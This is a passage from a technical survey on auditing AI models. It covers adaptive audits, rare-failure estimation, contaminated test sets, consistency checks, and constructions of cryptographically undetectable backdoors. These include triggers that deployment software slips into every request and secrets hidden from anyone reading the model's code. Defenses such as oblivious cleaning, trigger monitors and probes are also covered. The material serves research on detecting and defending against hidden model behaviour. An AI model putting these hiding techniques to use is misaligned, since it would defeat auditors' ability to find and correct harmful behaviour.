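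An auditor who knew where the weakness lay could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. A more realistic auditor trained small neural networks after each answer to predict which questions the model would get wrong, and then asked those. It found the weakness much more often than auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand. These small numbers are consistent with the count of 2,995, because 187 of the 448 questions were about chemistry and the failures were far from rare. The claim covers only subgroups of at least 5%, so it excludes a fault that affects one request in a thousand.

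The auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed model. Zhou and colleagues point out that these results are mathematically correct, since the model did pass those particular audits, but that people may mistake them for evidence of robustness. An auditor who asked only about biology would have passed every version of the model. A pass supports a claim about all subgroups only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find any failing subgroup, and even then the guarantee holds only as the budget grows without limit. Whether a strategy has this property depends on the auditor's skill, which a customer cannot judge from the certificate. Zhou and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that badly designed adversarial testing may amount to "security theater".

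Their other experiment suggests that real failures can have enough of a pattern for an adaptive auditor to exploit. It tested a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor, which saw only the text of each query and the result, learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

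### Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

A deployed model may answer billions of requests, and no auditor can run enough tests to observe failures that happen once in a billion requests. Several methods estimate such rates from far fewer tests, and each adds an assumption to make up for the missing data.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare output when the distribution of inputs is precisely specified. Wu and Hilton tested two methods on small language models. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, and the other fits a probability distribution to the model's scores for possible next words and extrapolates from it. The search worked better, and both beat plain sampling. To apply these methods to real use, an auditor must first be able to specify the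 distribution of real requests.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be measurable even if the model has never misbehaved in response to the request, because researchers can calculate how likely a given harmful answer is from the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's words. The forecast extends the pattern among the highest elicitation probabilities.

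Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Under the assumed law, each further tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. One request in 10,000 should then reach 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the law to the ten highest values in the test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

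The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. A trigger can break the first assumption, because adding it to a request may raise the elicitation probability from near zero to one, with no values in between. Attackers who adapt their requests to the model break the second.

An attacker can also send the same harmful request repeatedly. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast how many requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume the attempts are independent and the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves. The share of requests that have failed in all N attempts then shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where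 α is one of the parameters. If 40% have failed in all of the first 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should still have no success after 1,000. In their experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. If some requests can never succeed, however, the share levels off and the formula overstates the risk.

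*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as 0.001. Fifty occurrences in 500 samples then give an estimate of (50 × 0.001)/500, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates.

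For this, the auditor needs the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the original can give another harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives, 500 samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error.

Each such estimate also applies to only one request. When Angell and colleagues had harmful requests reworded without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

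In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate probabilities as low as 10^−9. Estimating such a probability to within about 10% by plain sampling would take around 100 billion runs. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the event often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the method needed at least 800 times less computation on average than plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples after retraining, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

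Yang and colleagues worked with two small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They mostly studied events such as the appearance of a particular word, because the true probability of such an event can be computed by other means. The auditor has to specify the event in advance and supply a signal that guides the retraining towards it. They also warn that their check on sample quality can give a good result even when the retrained copy misses whole classes of ways in which the event can happen.

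Other work uses a network's internals to estimate how likely rare events are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much probability lies in the region of the model's internal states that leads to the event. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) approximates how random inputs spread through a simple network, without any sampling. Its method can beat sampling on rare events, but it has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights.

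## Reused test sets and tasks whose answers can be checked against each other

These test counts are valid only if the model has never seen the tests, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. A public benchmark's questions and answers may be in the training data, and a private test can leak. A model that has memorised the answers passes all 3,000 tests, whatever it does with other requests.

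In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) works out what an evaluator can still learn from a test set that the developer may have used to build the model. The developer receives a random sample of inputs with correct answers and may use it in any way. The evaluator has the same sample, sees the model's answers to it, and must estimate the model's error rate on the distribution it was drawn from. The theory makes no assumptions about the model or its training.

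### When old tests are enough

Suppose the developer uses the 3,000 test requests to build two models that both answer them correctly. On all other requests, the first model is always right and the second is always wrong. The evaluator cannot tell them apart, just as it cannot tell a safe model from one whose trigger never appeared in the test. If a share p of real requests lies outside the 3,000, any estimate of accuracy is off by at least p/2 for one of the models. When requests are long and varied, hardly any of them recur, so p is close to 1.

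So if an evaluator can always estimate the error rate to within e from k old tests, some set of at most k inputs must have total probability at least 1 − 2e. Talwar calls a distribution *amenable* if small sets of inputs cover most of it. More exactly, it is amenable with a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … if, for every t, there is a set of at most t inputs that a random input falls outside with probability at most a_t. The numbers a_t must also get arbitrarily close to zero.

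Amenability is also sufficient. Talwar's evaluator splits the sample in two and uses the first part only to make a list of inputs. It then goes through the second part, scoring the model's answer if the input is on the list and counting a failure if it isn't. When a few inputs make up most of the use, nearly all of the second part is on the list, so counting the rest as failures lowers the score only slightly. Memorisation doesn't make the score misleading, because a model that has memorised the right answers to common questions will also give them to users. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask it what a monthly pass costs, and leaving that question out of the test because it is widespread online would make the test worse.

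The evaluator needs far more tests than with a fresh sample, though. Suppose 100 yes-or-no questions make up 98% of use. Under Talwar's bound, the evaluator would need about 1.6 million old tests to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with about 740 fresh ones. The bound may be higher than necessary, but in the worst case the number of tests must grow with the number of common questions. A question that makes up 1.2% of real use may make up only 1% of the sample, and a model that errs on exactly the questions the sample under-represents will have a lower error rate on the sample than in real use.

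Words are a good example of an amenable distribution. Talwar cites an analysis of 4.2 billion word occurrences on Reddit, with 3.46 million distinct words among them:

| Most common words | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 75% |
| 10,000 | nearly 93% |
| 100,000 | nearly 99% |

Once an evaluator has checked how a speech system pronounces the 10,000 most common words, they know how it handles about 93% of the words it will be given, even if its makers trained it on that list.

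Whole requests to a chatbot repeat much less often than individual words do. Talwar suggests that they may still fall into a small number of groups, and cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts belong to one of 66 tasks. But results on a few prompts are evidence about the rest of a group only if the model treats the whole group alike, and a model that has memorised the test prompts may not.

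The evaluator can check amenability from the sample. It uses one part to find the most common inputs and another to estimate how often inputs fall outside that set. Talwar's second evaluator uses these counts to compute upper and lower bounds on the error rate that are valid for any distribution. If inputs rarely repeat, the bounds are too far apart to be useful.

### The linearity test

Being able to ask the model new questions helps an evaluator, especially if the correct answers obey a known rule. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld gave the classic example in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993).

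A function f that turns a string of d bits into a single bit is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all strings x and y. Addition here is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and it works place by place on strings. The linear functions are the *parities*, each of which adds up the bits in some fixed set of places. For example, if f adds the first and third bits, then f(1010) = 0 and f(0110) = 1. The two strings sum to 1100, and f(1100) = 1 = 0 + 1.

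One round of the test has three steps:

1. Draw two strings x and y at random.
2. Ask for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A linear function always passes. If f differs from every linear function on at least a share ε of inputs, each round rejects it with probability at least ε. The proof compares f with every linear function ℓ. Let c_ℓ be the share of inputs on which f and ℓ agree minus the share on which they disagree. Fourier analysis gives two facts: the squares of all the c_ℓ add up to 1, and

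Pr[f passes a round] = 1/2 + (1/2) Σ c_ℓ³.

Let c be the largest of the c_ℓ. The sum of cubes is at most c times the sum of squares, and the squares sum to 1, so the sum of cubes is at most c. The nearest linear function disagrees with f on a share ε of inputs, so c = 1 − 2ε, and the probability of passing is at most 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)/2 = 1 − ε.

A function 5% away from linear therefore passes 60 rounds with probability at most 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Those rounds take 180 questions, however long the strings are. Fewer rounds are often enough. If the errors are scattered at random, a round fails when exactly one or all three of its answers are wrong, which happens 13.5% of the time, so about 20 rounds reject the function with a probability of about 95%.

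The evaluator needs no correct answers for this, and need not know which of the 2^d parities f is supposed to be. Each of the three questions is also a uniformly random string when taken alone, so a fixed function cannot treat test questions differently from other random ones. (A system with memory can, by making its third answer fit the first two.)

### Correcting a function with its own answers

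Suppose f agrees with some linear function ℓ on 95% of inputs, and the evaluator wants to know ℓ(x) for a particular x. Asking for f(x) doesn't help if x is among the other 5%, because f gives the same wrong answer every time. The evaluator can instead draw a random string r and compute f(x + r) − f(r). If both answers are right, the result is ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r), which equals ℓ(x). Both x + r and r are uniformly random, so each answer is wrong with probability 5%, and the result is wrong with probability at most 10%. The majority of nine such trials, each with a new r, is wrong less than one time in a thousand. Such a procedure is called a *self-corrector*, and some defences against hidden triggers reuse the idea.

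Talwar uses self-correctors to make old tests useful again. The linearity test alone is not enough. Suppose the right answers follow one parity, and the developer builds a model that answers the old tests correctly but follows a different parity everywhere else. The model passes the linearity test nearly every time, because the old tests are a tiny share of all strings. Yet it is wrong on about half of all inputs, since any two different parities disagree on exactly half.

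The evaluator can expose this model by computing the self-corrected answer to each old test. The strings x + r and r are almost never among the old tests, so the model almost never uses its memorised answers. The self-corrected answer is instead the parity that the model follows elsewhere, which contradicts the known correct answer on about half of the old tests.

The developer also can't choose a wrong parity that happens to fit. There are 2^100 parities on 100-bit strings, and each wrong one matches 120 random tests with probability 2^−120. The chance that any wrong parity matches all 120 is therefore below 2^−20, or one in a million. This bound covers every parity at once, so it holds even though the developer saw the tests first.

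Talwar's general result assumes that the correct answers follow some rule from a known class, and that the class has a self-corrector, which turns the model f into a function g in the class. The evaluator measures g's error rate on the old labelled tests, using enough of them to measure the error rate of every rule in the class to within α. The evaluator then uses fresh unlabelled inputs to measure how often f and g disagree, and adds this to g's error rate. With high probability, the total is at least the model's true error rate. It exceeds the true rate by at most a constant multiple of α, plus a factor that depends on the self-corrector times the distance from f to the nearest rule in the class.

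For parities on d bits this takes roughly d/α² labelled tests and as many fresh unlabelled inputs. The bits must be independent, and each may be 1 with any probability between 10% and 90%. Talwar has similar results for functions that depend on only a few of the bits.

Talwar acknowledges that with that many labelled tests, the evaluator could work out the right parity and would not need the model. But he argues that a foundation model often serves many tasks at once, that training a replacement may be expensive, and that the same model may need evaluating on several criteria. Learning can also be much harder than evaluating. If a small share of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that finding the parity is computationally infeasible for long strings, but this evaluation remains efficient.

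### Forecasts and decisions

Arithmetic has the structure that self-correction requires. An evaluator who doubts a model's answer to x × y, modulo some fixed number, can draw a random r, ask the model for (x + r) × y and r × y, and subtract the second answer from the first to compute x × y another way. Few of the tasks people want AI systems to do have this structure. Talwar sees a slight similarity in shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions, which makes a memorised letter useless. Several models' scores fell markedly when researchers did this.

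Many other tasks have rules that correct answers must obey, even though no self-corrector is known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use such rules to test models whose answers humans can't judge. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks the rule has made at least one error, although the check alone doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

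Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, which rates positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). When a player has only one legal move, the ratings before and after it should be the same. In 400,000 such comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of cases. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not change the rating either. Among 200,000 such positions, 6.1% had ratings that varied by more than 0.1, and in one published example the estimated chance of winning changed by 69%. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions, and it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect with more crimes on record.

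An auditor can turn such failures into a lower bound on the error rate. If two ratings that should be equal differ by more than 0.1, at least one of them is off by more than 0.05. In the forced-move comparisons, 0.4% of the pairs differed by more than 0.1, so at least 0.2% of the ratings were off by more than 0.05. The auditor can work this out without knowing the right rating for any position. In general, if a share v of checks fail and each check uses k answers, at least v/k of the answers are wrong. The checks give no upper bound, because two ratings can agree and both be wrong.

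Probabilities must satisfy many such rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues test ten of them in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), including the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. They measure a violation by the profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, someone could sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, for 60 cents per bet. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

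Paleka and colleagues' actual measure assumes a market that adjusts its prices logarithmically. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p + q = 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%. Both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%, but the same error gives a larger value near certainty.

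Forecasters that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, while other checks were poor predictors of accuracy. The checks are therefore attractive for questions about distant events, whose outcomes are not yet known. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the inconsistencies, the forecasts improved only on the checks used for the adjustment and became no more accurate. A certificate based on known checks would give owners a reason to make the same adjustment, and the correlation might then no longer hold.

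The correlation also does not hold everywhere. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) compares models that predict missing entries in tables of data and finds that, within a given dataset, the more accurate models are not systematically more consistent.

### Whether all the probabilities fit together

A model can pass every check on pairs of claims and still contradict itself. Suppose it claims that coins A and B always land differently, that B and C do, and that A and C do. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because a coin has only two sides. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) points out that, in general, consistency between pairs does not imply consistency overall, and that checking every subset is infeasible; thirty claims have about a billion subsets.

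The linearity test avoids this problem because a theorem shows that if random triples rarely fail the test, the whole function is close to a linear one. For probabilities, the corresponding question is whether all of a model's answers are close to those implied by a single *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every combination of events.

Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, shows how hard the exact version of this question is, even for a verifier who has the model's inner workings. Suppose a model states the probability of each x given each y, and of each y given each x. For instance, it might put the chance of a traffic jam at 50% whether or not it rains, and the chance of rain at 60% if there is a jam and 30% if there isn't. The first statement makes rain and jams independent and the second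 does not, so no joint distribution fits both. If all the probabilities are above zero, they fit some joint distribution exactly when

p(x₁|y₁) p(y₁|x₂) p(x₂|y₂) p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) p(x₁|y₂) p(y₂|x₂) p(x₂|y₁)

for every choice of x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03.

Anyone who finds four values that break the equation can quickly prove the inconsistency. But if x and y are strings of 100 bits, there are 2^400 combinations to check. Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. Computer scientists do not expect there to be a fast method for solving it, or a short proof of consistency for every consistent case. If some probabilities can be zero, the equation is no longer enough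 to show consistency, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover. Interactive proofs of consistency therefore exist in principle, though the honest prover may need exponential time. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (Paradise, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a verifier can check, in polynomial time, the consistency of a predictor that answers many questions about conditional probabilities.

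Tasks whose answers can be checked against each other are of interest because some proposals base safety on a predictor that honestly states how likely an unwanted outcome is. One such proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues for training a predictor that treats questions about future harms as questions of fact, with no tendency to imitate what people would say or to tell users what they want to hear. Consistency checks could expose a predictor that gives a plan a low chance of harm when asked directly but a higher one when asked about the plan's parts.

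### Consistent answers can all be wrong

The function that returns 0 for every input is linear, so it passes every round of the linearity test. A predictor that assigns every harm a probability of zero is also consistent. Consistency checks only narrow down the possible functions, and identifying the correct one requires other evidence.

There are only 2^100 linear functions on 100 bits, so 120 labelled tests are almost certainly enough to identify the right parity. Requiring probabilities to be consistent narrows the possibilities much less. A joint distribution over 100 yes-or-no events has 2^100 − 1 numbers that can be chosen almost freely, and the outcomes of a few thousand events don't come close to determining them. A predictor could therefore be consistent throughout and right about everything anyone has checked, but still be wrong about one kind of danger.

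Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might still reveal lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption may hold for a system that makes up each lie as it goes along, but not for one that answers every question from the same false picture of the world. Similarly, the linearity test does not expose a model that follows the wrong parity.

A self-corrector for harmlessness or honesty would have to recover the right answer to one request from the model's answers to others. This works for parities because x is the difference between two strings that are each completely random, and the answers for those two strings determine the answer for x. No one knows how to split a request for bomb-making instructions into two requests, each typical of what users send, so that the proper responses to them determine the proper response to the original.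 Splitting the request into steps does not work, because each step may be harmless even though the whole request is harmful.

Taking a majority vote over rewordings of a request resembles self-correction but lacks the property that makes self-correction work. The rewordings stay close to the original, so if the model handles the subject badly, or if every version contains the same trigger, most of the answers will be wrong. A model with a 5% error rate over all requests can still have a 100% error rate on the rewordings of one request.

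Talwar leaves open whether this kind of evaluation needs a self-corrector, and suggests that one whose output falls in a slightly larger class than the correct rules might suffice. Even that weaker corrector would need some relation between the right answers to different requests, and nobody has found such a relation for harmlessness.

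## Hidden behaviour that no efficient evaluator can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden way to change a model's answers that works only for someone who holds a secret key. An auditor who tests at random will probably miss the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, because it is rare. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor cannot find some triggers with any feasible amount of computation, and sometimes cannot even tell whether a model has one.

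*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company knows how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

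### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also produces a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the resulting models apart. More precisely, for any polynomial-time test, the difference between its probabilities of accepting the two kinds of model must shrink faster than any power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows.

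An efficient verifier therefore cannot certify that such a model has no backdoor. A verifier that accepts honestly trained models with probability at least 2/3 also accepts backdoored ones with probability of almost 2/3, so it cannot be both complete and sound. Nor can it certify that small changes to an input never change the model's answer. An efficient analysis of the weights could be sound only if it also failed to certify honestly trained models.

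The results depend on what the auditor can see:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Any model | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks trained on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA (or planted clique) is hard |

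A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions existing. The result for queries uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. An auditor who reads the model's code may see that it checks signatures, but still cannot find an input on which the model differs from the original. Seeing some altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

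The two results on backdoors that are undetectable from the weights are stronger but cover far fewer models. Both concern networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random, so neither applies directly to modern language models, which have many trained layers. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These backdoors are easy to copy, however, because anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can alter other inputs in the same way. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both impossible to copy and undetectable from the weights.

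Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the results to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Their honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, so even an evaluator with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart from the weights. For any input, the key-holder can find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such pairs without the key. Because the two distributions are so close, honestly trained models must almost always contain such pairs too. The malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing where they are, and the weights do not show whether anyone has this knowledge.

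Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers as before, but gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves it unchanged, whatever the training objective.

Undetectable backdoors do not invalidate certificates about average rates. If the honest model is accurate on the test distribution, an undetectably backdoored one must be too, so inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in that distribution. A claim that at most 0.1% of ordinary requests end in harm can still be true of a backdoored chatbot, as long as few users have the key.

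### A trigger in every real request

Srivastava's trapdoor theorem describes a trigger that an auditor almost never encounters but that every real request contains. It uses a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two halves, and the model misbehaves if the function maps the second half to the first. If each half has n bits, a random test input triggers the misbehaviour with probability 2^−n. The software around the deployed model has the trapdoor, so it can put a matching pair into every request. According to the theorem, no polynomial-time auditor with only query access can tell this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage.

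The theorem assumes that the auditor cannot compute the trigger function, even in its easy direction. An auditor who could compute it could trigger the hidden behaviour by choosing any second half, computing the first half from it and submitting the pair. The theorem therefore does not cover an auditor who can read the function from the weights.

Even with this condition, the assumption is too weak. A one-way function is hard to reverse at random values, but there can be particular values for which everyone knows a match. RSA, the best-known candidate for a trapdoor function, raises a number to a fixed power and takes the remainder after division by another number. It always maps 1 to 1, so an auditor who tries 1 for both halves sets off the trigger without knowing anything about the key. Srivastava's proof covers auditors who reverse the function, compute it forwards or guess at random,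 but not this one. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that nobody without the secret can produce any matching pair. Digital signatures provide this even when everyone can run the check, so the 2022 result for queries doesn't require hiding the check from the auditor.

Srivastava also argues that a large gap between how often the trigger appears in tests and in use comes from computational hardness, because a random trigger set has the same average probability under every distribution. But this holds only for distributions chosen independently of the trigger set, and in deployment someone who knows the secret can choose requests that fall in that set.

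A model can hide behaviour behind a password that no efficient evaluator could guess. Suppose it misbehaves whenever a request contains a particular random 128-bit string, and the deployment software adds that string to every request. An auditor who asked a billion questions a second for a century, with one guess in each, would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding it. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the model's other answers contain no information about the string.

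Cryptography also helps the builder protect the secret. If the secret is a fixed password, one leaked request reveals it. The builder could give each request a different random code, but without cryptography the model and the software would need a table with an entry for every possible request. Under a hardness assumption, the builder can replace the table with a short key and a quick computation, and can also hide the secret from someone who reads the model's code.

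In each of these cases, an auditor who tests real requests as the model receives them, including everything the software adds, will encounter the trigger on the first try.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In their definition, a successful procedure turns any sufficiently accurate model into essentially the same clean one, so the result barely depends on which accurate model the attacker supplies.

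The defender needs the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled samples. The correct answers must also follow a pattern of a known kind, which the defender usually has to assume.

One of their methods covers functions of n yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, and the method requires each weight in the true function to be either zero or at least τ in size. Any sufficiently accurate model must then give noticeable weight to the same parities as the true function. The defender finds those parities by querying the model and re-estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. The supplied model affects only the list of parities, which is the same for every accurate model.

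The accuracy requirement is strict. If the correct answers come from a decision tree that asks at most 6 questions about 64 input variables, τ is 1/32, and the supplied model may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about one in 147,000. An auditor would need about 440,000 tests without an error to establish this with 95% confidence. The method can still be worthwhile, because computer scientists conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time as the number of variables, n, grows.

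For linear functions of real numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues clean one answer at a time, using a method related to the self-correctors for parities. The method needs labelled examples only for the accuracy check, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of variables n. However, the guaranteed error is 20n times the error of the supplied model. With 100 variables, guaranteeing a cleaned price estimate to within $10,000 requires a model that is correct to within $5 on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the factor grows roughly as (nd²)^d.

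All these methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known region, which is not true of requests to a chatbot. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the model gives the defender no more than a similar number of labelled examples would, so the defender would do just as well to train a new model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy in 2022, which was to average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. The defender must know that the correct answer changes slowly between neighbouring inputs, and must know an upper limit on how much the key-holder alters an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker who targets one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all its neighbours, which makes the average wrong too.

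Backdoors can also enter through *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants examples in the data that an honest trainer uses. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that many defences are built against one kind of attack and generalise poorly. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model, generalises better but produces less accurate models. The paper argues for provable detection because its authors knew of no mitigation that both guaranteed a detection rate and had a known polynomial running time. The 2024 methods run in polynomial time, but they guarantee a clean result instead of a detection rate, and only for tasks of the right form. Detecting poison in the training data, when they are available, is a different problem from detecting a backdoor in the weights, and the impossibility results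 for weights do not rule it out.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A monitor that runs alongside a deployed model has an advantage over an auditor who works beforehand, because it sees the triggering input itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean model f from a known class.
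2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and may differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The defender sees all the weights but is given no correct answers. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who chose it could make the clean and backdoored models look alike to any defender.

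If computing time is unlimited, how often the defender can be right depends on the class's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The best defender is right with probability 1 − Θ(dε), or 1/2 if that is larger. The defence repeatedly trains a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to a new sample of about 1/(5ε) random inputs. Most of these samples contain none of the altered inputs, so most of the fresh models learn the clean behaviour. The defender rejects the input in question if most of the fresh models answer it differently from the suspect model.

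The proof limits the error to about 15dε. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. At one input in 10,000, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore stronger for rarer triggers, which are harder to find by testing, so the two methods could be combined. About three million clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, triggers more common than one in a million, and this defence limits the error from rarer ones.

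For a large neural network, though, the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights, which can be in the billions. The general defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for every class that is efficiently learnable from examples, but not for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The negative result assumes that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. The latter is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs of the same size that behave identically. Under those assumptions, an efficient defender who has the weights and the triggering input can do little better than guess.

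Some models can be defended without any learning. Suppose the model is a decision tree with 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random bits. A random input reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. Suppose x* reaches a leaf after a questions in f and after b questions in f*, and the two trees disagree on x*. Those questions check at most a + b bits, and the trees also disagree on every input that matches x* on those bits, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees differ on less than 2^−40 of inputs, a + b must be more than 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above 20, and the defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf that deep.

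Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it depends on how the model computes its answer. They had few other examples of such defences and left open whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits.

### Reading the model's internal states

An auditor with access to the weights can train a *probe*, a program that reads a model's internal state while it processes an input and reports whether the hidden behaviour is active. Srivastava describes a probe by two probabilities. It stays silent on an input without the trigger with probability α₀, and raises an alarm on an input with the trigger with probability α₁. The *probe quality* is

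γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that ignores the input. If both probabilities are 90%, γ is 0.8.

The auditor can correct for the probe's known errors. If a share p of real inputs contains the trigger, the expected share of alarms is γp + (1 − α₀). With γ = 0.8, an alarm rate of 34% therefore means that p = (0.34 − 0.10)/0.8, or 30%. The auditor then combines p with estimates of the average harm on inputs with and without the trigger. Srivastava's bound says that the result is within ε_R of the true average harm, except with probability η, if the auditor has at least

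18/(γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

samples from each of the test and deployment distributions. For γ = 0.8, ε_R = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this comes to about 61,700 from each.

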